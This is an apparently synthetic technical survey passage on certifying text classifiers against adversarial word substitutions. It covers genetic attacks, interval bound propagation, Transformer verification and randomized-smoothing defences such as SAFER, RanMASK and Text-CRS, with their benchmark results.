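The first penalty pushes the vectors of opposites apart until they are at right angles. The third keeps words near their old neighbours, so a word that appears in neither list still moves with words that do. The lists held 12,802 pairs of opposites and 31,828 pairs of synonyms, and adjusting the vectors took under two minutes on a laptop.

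After the adjustment, the nearest neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". The neighbours of "expensive" included "costly" and "pricey" but also "afford", which can't replace "expensive" in any sentence. An attacker therefore has to check that a candidate word fits the sentence.

### The genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, designed a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's probabilities. It makes a single replacement as follows:

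1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. List its eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors and discard any at a distance above 0.5.
3. Keep the four that fit the context best according to a language model, a program that estimates how likely a word is in a given place.
4. Try each of the four on the classifier and insert the one that most raises the probability of the wrong category.

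Repeating these steps alone fooled the classifier on 52% of reviews. The full attack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps many partial solutions and combines them. It starts with 60 altered copies of the text, each with one replacement. If the most damaging copy fools the classifier, the search stops. Otherwise, the program keeps that copy and makes 59 new ones. For each new copy, it picks two parents from the current copies, favouring those that do more damage, takes each word from one parent or the other at random, and then makes one more replacement. The search stops after 20 rounds if it hasn't succeeded.

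The genetic attack targeted an LSTM with 90% accuracy on IMDB and could change at most a fifth of the words in a review. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, it changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and made a few similar swaps, which moved the prediction from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60%. On SNLI, the attack succeeded 70% of the time. The sentences it could alter averaged only nine words, which left few places to make changes.

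Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated how similar the altered reviews were to the originals, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23, close to the midpoint of 2.5.

Alzantot and colleagues also tested adversarial training as a defence. They attacked 1,000 training reviews, added the altered reviews to the training data and retrained the LSTM from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of those 1,000 altered reviews correctly but was no more robust on test reviews. The attack can produce far more than 1,000 examples, so the trial is weak evidence about adversarial training on a larger scale.

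### Fixing the perturbation set

The genetic attack looks up neighbours again after every swap, so a word can pass through several near-synonyms and end up far from the original word. This makes it hard to define exactly which texts the attacker can reach, and a proof requires that definition. Jia and colleagues therefore listed each word's substitutes once, from the original text, and allowed only one replacement per position. They scored substitutes with a language model that used six words of context on either side, compared with one in the original attack, and rejected any that made the passage more than about 150 times less likely.

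Some odd swaps remained, and a certificate has to cover these as well. In their examples, "the worst movie" became "the toughest movie" and "bad" became "wicked".

Giving all synonyms the same vector would make every synonym swap harmless, but chains of near-synonyms would then give "good" and "bad" the same vector too. The group containing both would include about three-quarters of the words that an attacker could replace.

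### A box around each word

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps the words separate. For each position i in the text, it finds the lowest and highest value that any permitted word has in each coordinate j of its vector φ:

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all words w in S(x, i)

These limits define a box that contains every permitted word. The box for "good" only has to contain the direct substitutes for that word, not their own substitutes, so substitutions do not form a chain.

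The box also contains points that match no word, and these can spoil a proof. Suppose a text consists of one word with the vector (1.0, 0.4), and the only permitted substitute has the vector (0.6, 0.1). The classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The two words score

2(1.0) − 0.4 − 1 = 0.6 and 2(0.6) − 0.1 − 1 = 0.1

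Both are positive, so the classifier is robust on this text. In the box, x₁ runs from 0.6 to 1.0 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.4. The lowest score in the box combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂:

2(0.6) − 0.4 − 1 = −0.2

Neither word has the vector (0.6, 0.4), but IBP's intervals include it. The lower bound is negative, so IBP can't certify the text even though no permitted swap changes the answer.

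### Carrying the bounds through the network

A real classifier has several layers, and IBP computes a new interval for every unit in each of them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, had worked out an efficient way to do this for image classifiers. They describe each box by its midpoint μ and its radius r, which is half its width. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns these into

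μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| holds the weights with any minus signs removed. In the worked example the midpoint is (0.8, 0.25) and the radius (0.2, 0.15). The new midpoint is 0.35 and the new radius 2(0.2) + 1(0.15) = 0.55, which again gives a range from −0.2 to 0.9. For a function that only ever rises, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), it's enough to apply the function to both ends of the interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

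Text models also multiply uncertain quantities, and Jia and colleagues added rules for this. If one number lies between −1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, their lowest and highest possible products each occur at a combination of end points. The four combinations give −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the interval runs from −4 to 8. An LSTM needs this rule because its gates multiply its memory by numbers between 0 and 1.

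Models with attention, which decide how much weight each word gets, need a rule for the softmax function too. Softmax turns a list of scores z into weights that add up to one. The weight of word c is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

highest weight = exp(u_c) / ( exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ) ), summing over the other words j

Swapping u and ℓ gives the lowest weight. If there are two words and each score lies between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Both limits are correct, but the bounds for later layers are calculated as if the two weights were independent. They therefore include the case where both weights are 0.73, which is impossible because the weights always add up to one.

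At the network's output, the program compares the lowest possible score for the correct category with the highest possible score for each other category. If the correct category's score is higher in every comparison, the certificate is valid for every combination of permitted words.

### Training for tight bounds

These bounds are so loose on an ordinarily trained network that they certify almost nothing. Gowal and colleagues found that including the bounds in the training loss can make them tight. On MNIST digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, IBP showed that their trained network's error was at most 8.21%, while a far slower and more exact method gave 8.05%.

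Jia and colleagues used the same idea for text. For each training example z they minimised

(1 − κ) · f(z, θ) + κ · u(z, θ)

where f is the usual loss and u is the highest loss that the intervals allow. The number κ sets the balance between the two and was 0.8 for the IMDB models. Unlike adversarial training, this lowers a figure that the true worst loss can't exceed.

Using full-sized boxes from the start makes this hard to learn, so Jia and colleagues widened them gradually, multiplying each box's extent around the original word by a factor ε that rose from 0 to 1 during training. In the worked example, with (1.0, 0.4) as the original word, the lowest score in the shrunken box is 0.6 − 0.8ε. The text has a certificate until ε reaches 0.75, after which training has to change the network to keep it.

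Using full-sized boxes throughout training lowered certified accuracy on development reviews from 72.5% to 67.6% for a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters to each run of neighbouring words. For an LSTM, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 43.7%. These drops may overstate the value of gradual widening, because κ was still rising from zero in those runs. With both ε and κ fixed from the start, the LSTM reached 62.0%.

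The choice of word vectors mattered more. Pretrained vectors for a word's synonyms fill only a small part of the box that encloses them. Jia and colleagues therefore added a trainable layer that transforms each word's vector separately, and drew the box around the transformed vectors. Without this change, they couldn't get a CNN above 52.2%.

They also deleted all words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary from the reviews before training and testing. These words have no substitutes, so a network could otherwise obtain certificates by relying on them and ignoring the rest.

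### Results on film reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues ran the genetic attack on 1,000 IMDB test reviews, for twice as many rounds as the original experiments. The table compares three designs. The simplest averages a review's word vectors before classifying the review. Data augmentation adds four copies of each training review, with words randomly substituted.

| Design | Normal training, under attack | Data augmentation, under attack | Certified training, under attack | Certified training, certified |
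|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vectors | 9.6% | 34.6% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| CNN | 7.9% | 35.2% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | 6.9% | 33.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The CNN's clean accuracy fell from 89% with normal training to 81% with certified training. The certified network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it larger didn't help. This suggests the training objective limited its accuracy, perhaps because the bounds were still too loose.

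Certifying the CNN on 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the genetic attack on them took over 3 hours. Each epoch took two to four times as long as in normal training.

With certified training, the attack either succeeded after a couple of word swaps or failed, whereas with normal training some reviews flipped only after many swaps. When the attack succeeded, the certified network's confidence in its original answer had been above 70% in only 14% of cases, compared with 92% for the normally trained network.

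Certified training had a much smaller advantage over data augmentation on SNLI, where sentences are short. Models using averaged word vectors reached 75.0% accuracy under attack with certified training and 68.5% with data augmentation. Randomly altered training copies can cover a fair share of the possible changes to a nine-word sentence, but hardly any of those to a long review.

Harmful combinations of substitutions are also rare, so random sampling is a poor way to find them. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) fooled BERT on more than 89.7% of IMDB reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for over 90% of the reviews, BERT correctly classified more than nine in ten randomly substituted versions. A model can therefore handle ordinary variation in wording well and still be vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

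### Limiting the number of edits

The certificates of Jia and colleagues cover changes to every word in a text at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, instead allowed at most δ edits, which could be synonym swaps or typing errors that hit a neighbouring key. A box around these edited texts would be needlessly large because it would also include texts in which every word or letter has changed.

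They built a tighter region from the texts that differ from the original by one edit. Let x₀ be the original text, as one long vector, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the shifts that single edits cause. The region has corners at x₀ and at x₀ + δd₁, x₀ + δd₂ and so on, and contains every weighted average of these corners. A text with exactly δ edits is such an average, since

x₀ + d₁ + … + d_δ = (1/δ) · [ (x₀ + δd₁) + … + (x₀ + δd_δ) ]

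With fewer edits, x₀ makes up the rest of the average. The program runs each corner through the network's first layer, records the lowest and highest value of every unit, and uses ordinary IBP from the second layer on. In the worked example, δ = 1, so the corners are the two words themselves, the lowest score is the true 0.1, and the text is certified. With a larger δ, the corners lie well beyond any real word, and the bounds become looser again.

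Huang and colleagues kept δ small enough to test every permitted version of each text, up to 1,436,026 for a single sentence, so they could measure true robust accuracy. They used film review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), allowed up to three edits to each, and used HotFlip as the attack.

| Training | Typos: clean | Typos: HotFlip | Typos: all versions | Synonyms: clean | Synonyms: HotFlip | Synonyms: all versions |
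|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Random edits | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Adversarial training seemed to work better than certified training against typos, but its accuracy fell from 74.9% to 25.8% in the exhaustive test. The HotFlip attack had missed successful typos, such as changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", which turned the prediction from negative to positive. A developer who relied on HotFlip alone would have picked the wrong model.

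In the synonym experiments, where no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, certified training gained only 1.9 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training and lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy. Together with the IMDB and SNLI figures, this suggests that certified training is worthwhile mainly when the attacker can choose from a very large number of versions of a text.

Huang and colleagues took their synonyms from the paraphrase collection PPDB and required the same part of speech, so their percentages aren't comparable with those of Jia and colleagues. They also tried counter-fitted vectors as the classifier's input. Synonyms then lie closer together, which shrinks the region IBP has to cover, and the number of texts it could certify rose by up to 33.2%.

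### Why bounds loosen with depth

Both teams worked with small networks. Huang and colleagues used a single convolutional layer and expected the bounds to get looser as layers were added, because IBP computes a range for each unit without accounting for how the units depend on one another. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero, but IBP gives it a range from −2 to 2. The next layer then starts from this inflated range.

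Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example of how quickly IBP's overestimates can grow. A network processes a text word by word and stores two numbers, a and b. At each word it replaces a with 0.6(a + b) and b with 0.6(b − a), then adds a small contribution from the word, which an attacker can vary by up to ε/2 either way. The update rotates the pair (a, b) by 45 degrees and shortens it by about 15%, so the effect of earlier changes fades, and the attacker can never push the pair further than 4.7ε from zero. But IBP uses only the fact that a and b each lie between −r and r, so it must allow a + b to reach 2r, and therefore 0.6(a + b) to reach 1.2r. The interval grows by a fifth with every word, and after 50 words its radius is nearly 23,000ε.

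Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. It depends on the network's design. In Mamba, a recent alternative to the Transformer, each number in the memory is multiplied by its own factor between 0 and 1 and never mixes with the others in that step, so the memory itself adds no wrapping. Xie and Alanwar found that in trained LSTMs and similar networks, the intervals became too wide to be useful after a few dozen tokens.

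Stacking layers also loosens the bounds. According to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), the tightness of the bounds in an untrained network falls polynomially with width but exponentially with depth. Training against the bounds can offset some of this loosening, as it did for Jia and colleagues' LSTM, but the LSTM still had the lowest certified accuracy of the three designs.

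### The first bounds for Transformers

By 2020 the best text classifiers were Transformers, which stack many attention layers. In each layer, every word's new vector depends on all the other words and on products of uncertain numbers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) produced the first certificates for Transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. Their method bounds each unit with two linear formulas in the input vectors, one never above the unit's value and one never below it, instead of with fixed limits such as −1 and 1. If two units depend on the input in the same way, the formulas cancel when a later layer subtracts one unit from the other.

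Products need special treatment because xy isn't linear. If x is at least ℓₓ and y lies between ℓᵧ and uᵧ, then (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓᵧ) and (x − ℓₓ)(uᵧ − y) can't be negative. Multiplying these out gives

ℓᵧx + ℓₓy − ℓₓℓᵧ ≤ xy ≤ uᵧx + ℓₓy − ℓₓuᵧ

Both bounds are linear in x and y. For softmax, Shi and colleagues bound the exponential function between two straight lines and treat division as multiplication by a reciprocal.

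They measured how far one word's vector could move in any direction before the certificate failed. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary in that position and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the answer. These are averages for ten Yelp reviews of at most 32 words:

| Transformer layers | Certified distance, IBP | Certified distance, linear bounds | Distance to nearest harmful word |
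|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Going from one layer to three cut the distance IBP could certify more than 400,000-fold, and the distance the linear bounds could certify about sevenfold. This comparison somewhat favours the linear bounds, because the networks were trained normally and IBP does much better on networks trained for it. Even the linear bounds covered only 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word at three layers. Shi and colleagues also simplified the networks' normalisation step to keep the bounds tight, allowed changes to only one or two words, and considered BERT too difficult to certify.

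La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, applied linear bounds to CNNs and LSTMs in the same way. For some IMDB reviews, the certified distance around a single word was larger than the whole space of word vectors, so no replacement for that word could change the classification, whatever the replacement meant. This guarantee is stronger than robustness to synonyms requires, and it would be a fault if the word were "not", since replacing it can reverse the meaning of a review.

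Linear bounds can also help with training. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) describes a method for training Transformers and LSTMs against synonym swaps. The method starts with linear bounds and gradually shifts to IBP, which requires less computation, then uses linear bounds again to certify the trained model.

Progress on larger Transformers has been slow. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, still use the method of Shi and colleagues as their state-of-the-art baseline, but improve how it bounds products. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the older method uses x as the upper limit on xy, but y is equally valid. For x = 0.9 and y = 0.2, the product is 0.18, and the two limits are 0.9 and 0.2. Taking the smaller limit would be best, but the result is no longer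 linear, so Liu and colleagues write it as x − ReLU(x − y) and use existing techniques for bounding ReLU. This gave tighter certificates on most of 1,400 test problems, but took somewhat longer.

Their models were small Transformers and TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. They described the field as "at a very early stage". Certificates for full-sized BERT came from randomised smoothing, which needs only the model's outputs and so avoids tracing bounds through its layers.

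## 2020–2023: certificates from random word changes

Randomised smoothing takes the network's majority answer over many randomly altered copies of an input. A deliberate change to the input can shift the vote by only a limited amount, so a large enough lead guarantees that the answer stays the same.

### Gaussian noise on images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large the lead must be for images. Earlier researchers had proposed the technique but proved looser guarantees. The random alteration is Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Suppose the network f gives the most common answer on a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up on a share p_B. Then the majority answer stays the same under any change to the image whose Euclidean length is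 less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced the observed vote. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the vote was 90% correct, the classifier whose accuracy drops most after this move is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Cohen and colleagues calculated how far the cloud can move before that classifier loses its correct majority. Any other classifier with the same vote keeps its majority for at least that distance.

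The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a smoothed 50-layer network had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

The program estimates the vote shares because nobody can compute them exactly. It picks a likely winner from 100 noisy copies, then uses 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. Certifying an image this way took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction needed 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, but the program gave no answer when the vote was too close.

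Gaussian noise does not suit words, which cannot change by small amounts. A developer could add the noise to word embeddings, but the certificate would then cover only changes within a certain distance in the embedding space, and that distance is a poor guide to whether a word swap keeps the meaning. Text researchers therefore randomly changed the words themselves instead of adding Gaussian noise.

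### SAFER: random substitution

Ye, Gong and Liu's *SAFER* gives each word x two lists. The synonym set S(x) holds the words that the attacker may substitute for x. The replacement list P(x), which is usually longer, holds the defender's substitutes and x itself. To make a randomised copy of a text, the program replaces every word with one drawn at random from its replacement list.

Suppose the attacker changes "found" to "discovered". If each word has a list of 100 replacements and the lists have 95 words in common, then 95% of the draws for "discovered" could equally have been draws for "found". The overlap q is this common share for the worst synonym that the attacker could choose:

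q = min over x′ in S(x) of |P(x) ∩ P(x′)| / |P(x)|

If the attacker changes several words, the program can match up the random copies of the two texts with probability q₁ × q₂ × …, one factor for each changed word. No category's vote share can therefore move by more than one minus this product. The winner might lose that much while the runner-up gains it, so the certificate requires

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − q₁q₂…)

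With vote shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the gap is 0.6. If the attacker changes two words with overlaps of 0.90 and 0.95, the product is 0.855 and the required gap is 0.29, so the text passes. If the attacker changes ten words with overlaps of 0.95, the product is about 0.60 and the required gap about 0.80, so the text fails. The certificate can cover at most six such words with this vote, and at most 13 even with a unanimous vote.

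Yet Ye and colleagues certified reviews of more than 200 words against an attacker who could change every word at once. This is possible only if nearly all the overlaps are 1 or very close to it, and the way they built the replacement lists makes such overlaps common. They first grouped all words connected by chains of synonyms. If a group has fewer than K words, each word's list is the whole group. Otherwise, its list is the K nearest members. All words in a small group therefore have the same list, so the overlap q is 1 and swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote.

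This comes close to giving all synonyms the same vector, the shortcut that put "good" and "bad" into one class when Jia and colleagues tried it. The limit K keeps large groups from merging completely. Ye and colleagues measured its effect with a CNN on IMDB:

| List size K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
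| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Short lists overlap too little to certify many reviews. With lists of 1,000 words, nearly every correct answer is certified, but the random copies lose so much of the original meaning that the classifier gets a third of the reviews wrong.

Ye and colleagues also applied the method to BERT. They trained its top layer on randomly altered reviews and reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB, which they believed was the first useful certificate for a model of that size. An undefended BERT's accuracy fell from 91% on clean text to 20.1% under the TextFooler attack.

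### Scores from different synonym lists

*SAFER* reports 79.74% certified accuracy on IMDB for the interval method of Jia and colleagues, while Jia and colleagues' own paper reports 74.2%. The figures can both be right because the test setups differed. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight neighbours per word and used a language model to remove those that didn't fit the sentence. In *SAFER*, Ye and colleagues allowed every word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 and did not check the context. They also adjusted the word vectors in an extra step, retrained the network and tested it on a different sample of reviews.

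For a fixed classifier, adding a word to a synonym set can only remove certificates, because the proof must cover one more substitution. The same classifier can therefore score higher with shorter synonym lists, so a fair comparison between methods needs the same lists. With lists matched, random substitution with a CNN scored 81.16% and the interval method 79.74%, a difference about the size of the sampling error on 1,250 reviews. The advantage was clearer on Amazon reviews with five possible labels, at 24.92% to 14.00%, although both scores are low.

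Certified accuracy can differ even when the word lists match. A later team ran SAFER with BERT on IMDB, again with lists of 100 words, and got a certified accuracy of 82.8% instead of 87.35%. It used 500 reviews and a stricter confidence level.

### RanMASK: hiding words

A certificate based on synonym lists gives no guarantee against an attacker who uses words outside those lists. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced RanMASK, which doesn't need the lists. It makes many copies of a text, replaces most of the words in each copy with placeholders at random, and classifies each copy. BERT and RoBERTa cope well with the missing words because they learned to fill in such gaps during their original training.

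If a text has h words and each copy keeps k of them, an attacker who changes d words can affect only the copies that keep at least one changed word. Their share is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. In every other copy, the changed words are hidden and the network receives exactly the same input as before. The winner's vote share can therefore fall by at most Δ, and the answer is safe if p − Δ > 0.5.

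For a 20-word text with four words kept and a two-class vote of 0.95, the calculation is:

| Changed words | Largest possible shift Δ | Vote that must remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The certified radius is 2. The attacker may replace those two words with anything, including a misspelling, but may not add or remove words.

Zeng and colleagues count only changes that preserve the meaning as attacks, but their bound also covers replacements that change the correct answer, such as "terrible" for "good". A large radius is therefore more desirable for classifying news by topic, which many words usually indicate, than for classifying sentiment, which can depend on a single word.

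Their RoBERTa results reflect this difference. The median radius is the largest number of changed words for which at least half the test texts have a certificate, counting misclassified texts as failures. SST2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

| Words hidden | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, median radius | SST2, clean accuracy | SST2, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
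| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

When 90% of the words are hidden, most copies of a short review lose the one word that expressed an opinion, and the classifier does no better than guessing. News items, however, are still recognisable from a handful of words.

*RobustMask* (2025) applies masking to models that rank texts rather than classify them. An attacker targeting such a model alters a document to change its position in the ranking.

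### The correction factor

The published radii rest on a slightly different formula from the one above. Zeng and colleagues multiply the shift by a factor β and require

p − βΔ > 0.5

β is the share of correct votes among those copies of the original text that keep at least one of the words the attacker will change. The reasoning is sound, because an attacker can't take away a vote that was already wrong. But the value of β depends on which words the attacker picks, and the defender doesn't know that in advance.

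Zeng and colleagues estimated β by picking random sets of words, measuring the share of correct votes for each set and averaging. The average was so close to the overall vote share p that they used p in their experiments instead. But a certificate has to hold for the worst set of words, and an average over random sets gives little information about that set. A sensible attacker changes the words the classifier relies on most, and the copies that keep those words are correct more often than average.

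The certificate can fail, for example, on the same 20-word text with four words kept and a vote of 0.82. Setting β to 0.82 gives 0.82 − 0.82 × 0.37 = 0.52 for two changed words, so the program reports a radius of 2. But suppose two words carry most of the sentiment, and the classifier is right on every copy that keeps at least one of them. These copies are 37% of the total, and the true β for this pair is 1. If the attacker's replacements make the classifier wrong on all these copies, the correct vote falls to 0.82 − 0.37 = 0.45 and the majority answer changes. Taking more samples would not help, because the error is in the value of β.

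The proof therefore holds only with β = 1, which gives the simpler bound in the table. In the example with a vote of 0.95, the choice of β makes no difference, because certification fails at three changed words either way. But the published radii of five words on AG News and two on SST2 are estimates, not guaranteed lower bounds.

The overstatement may be small. For a 42-word news item with eight words kept, a radius of 3 requires a vote above 0.96 with β set to p and above 0.98 with β set to 1. In *CERT-ED*, a paper on certificates from random deletion, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) retested RanMASK on AG News with 80% of the words hidden. They found a median radius of 2, where Zeng and colleagues had reported 3. A stricter β could cause a drop of that size, but so could differences in training or sampling.

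### Votes that hide the attacker's progress

RanMASK also did well against actual attacks. On AG News, with 90% of the words hidden, its accuracy under TextFooler was 55.1%, compared with 15.8% for undefended RoBERTa and 24.6% for FreeLB. These results may overstate its robustness, because a majority vote can make an attack fail without making the classifier more robust.

TextFooler changes one word at a time and keeps the changes that lower the correct category's score. If the copies are nearly identical, they nearly all vote the same way, and the vote share stays near 100% until the answer is about to flip. The attacker then can't tell which changes are helping. Averaging the network's raw scores over the copies, instead of counting votes, restores that information. Zeng and colleagues compared the two on AG News with BERT:

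| Defence | Accuracy under TextFooler, majority vote | Accuracy under TextFooler, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6% | 26.1% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 51.9% | 47.3% |

With majority voting, hiding 5% of the words seems to work better than hiding 90%, even though the certified radius at 5% is close to zero. With averaged scores, hiding 90% seems to work better. This is the text equivalent of the hidden gradients that misled image researchers, and Zeng and colleagues recommend averaged scores for research. They note that the comparison also favours SAFER because SAFER used the same synonym table as TextFooler.

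*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reached a similar conclusion. A model trained on randomly masked text resisted attack best when it used a single masked copy per prediction, and became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew. More copies also make the output steadier, so much of the apparent robustness had come from random variation in the answers.

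Heavy masking also lowers accuracy on ordinary text. In the tests reported in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), RanMASK lost more clean accuracy than other defences. Masking 30% of the words instead of 90% recovered some of that accuracy, but the certificates depend on heavy masking.

### Text-CRS: four kinds of change

SAFER and RanMASK cover only substitutions. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, set out to certify reordering, insertion and deletion as well. They represent a text as a list of word embeddings plus a list of positions, and choose a different kind of random noise for each type of change:

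| Change | Random noise | Quantity that the radius limits | Certified accuracy, BERT on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Synonym swaps, with close synonyms more likely | Total steps down the synonym lists | 89.6% |
| Reordering | Shuffling words within groups | Total places that words move | 92.2% |
| Insertion | Shuffling the whole text, Gaussian noise on embeddings | Places moved and distance between embeddings | 90.8% |
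| Deletion | Shuffling the whole text, deleting words at random | Places moved and number of words deleted | 91.4% |

For substitution, they objected to SAFER's equal treatment of all replacements. "Excellent" is closer to "good" than "admirable" is, so it should appear more often in the random copies. Their noise makes each step down a word's list of synonyms less likely by a constant factor e^(−ε), with ε = 5/s for a list of s words. One of their two formulas for the radius is

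−(1/ε) · ln(1 − p_A + p_B)

and the program uses whichever formula gives the larger value. With lists of 100 words and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this one gives 20 × 1.61 ≈ 32 steps. The attacker could replace 32 words with their nearest synonyms or eight words with their fourth-nearest. SAFER's certificate, in contrast, allows any listed synonym in every position.

The accuracies in the table come from the lowest noise setting. Undefended BERT had 91.5% clean accuracy. Across all datasets and models, the best certified accuracies averaged 90.2%, a point below the undefended average. But Zhang, Hong and colleagues give these percentages without a radius. Nearly every correct answer has a certificate for some tiny change, so they reflect the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy more than its robustness. At larger radii, certified accuracy declined and then dropped abruptly to zero.

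Their method beat SAFER and CISS, a hybrid of interval bounds and smoothing, at substitution in all but two settings, though they report that it won in every one. SAFER led by 82.8% to 82.6% on Amazon reviews with an LSTM and short lists, and CISS led by 84.0% to 78.8% on IMDB with BERT and long lists.

Their headline gain of 64 points over SAFER depends largely on how they scored SAFER. They collected altered texts from five attacks that had fooled undefended models, and certified 81.7% of these on average. SAFER cannot certify reordering, insertion or deletion, so they scored it as zero on four of the five attacks. On TextFooler, which uses only substitutions, they certified 88.0% and SAFER certified 86.5%. If SAFER's correct answers on the other attacks count even without a certificate, the average gain shrinks to 5.5 points. None of the attacks was run against the smoothed classifiers.

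The certificates for insertion are the weakest part. Because an inserted word can be any word, Zhang, Hong and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the whole text and apply the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. This brings back the problem of distance. At a radius of 2 in BERT's embedding space, the certificate covered about 53% of insertions drawn from the five nearest words but only 11% of those drawn from the nearest 50.

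Word position limits the certificates more severely. The reordering radius is λ(p_A − p_B), where λ controls how far the noise shuffles words and is at most the text length n. Inserting a word at the start moves the other n − 1 words one place each. In the Text-CRS representation, the new word also moves from the last place to the first, another n − 1 places. The total is 2(n − 1), or 78 for a 40-word text, while the radius can't exceed 40 even with a unanimous vote. Huang, Marchant and colleagues therefore call the certificates vacuous as a guarantee against arbitrary single edits in texts of more than two words. Text-CRS can still certify particular insertions, such as one near the end, but a defender can't choose where the attacker will insert a word. Later deletion-based methods don't track positions.

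### Copies and confidence

All these certificates hold only with a stated probability, because the program estimates the vote from a sample.

| Method | Copies used to certify one input | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (images) | 100,000 | 99.9% |
| SAFER | 5,000 | 99% |
| RanMASK | 5,000 | 95% |
| Text-CRS | 100,000 | 99.9% |

At 95% confidence, sampling error alone could produce an average of up to 50 false certificates per 1,000 texts, compared with up to one at 99.9%. The actual number should be lower because most votes are not close to the limit.

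Extra copies buy a smaller safety margin. SAFER subtracts

2 · √( (ln(1/δ) + ln m) / 2n )

from the measured lead, where δ is the permitted chance of error, m the number of categories and n the number of copies. With two categories, δ = 0.01 and 5,000 copies, the margin is 0.046. The text with two changed words and a required gap of 0.29 therefore needs a measured gap of about 0.34, which its 0.6 easily meets. Using 100,000 copies would cut the margin to 0.010 for twenty times the computation. Image certificates gain more from large samples because their radius keeps growing as the vote approaches 100%. Even if every copy agrees, certifying a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies.

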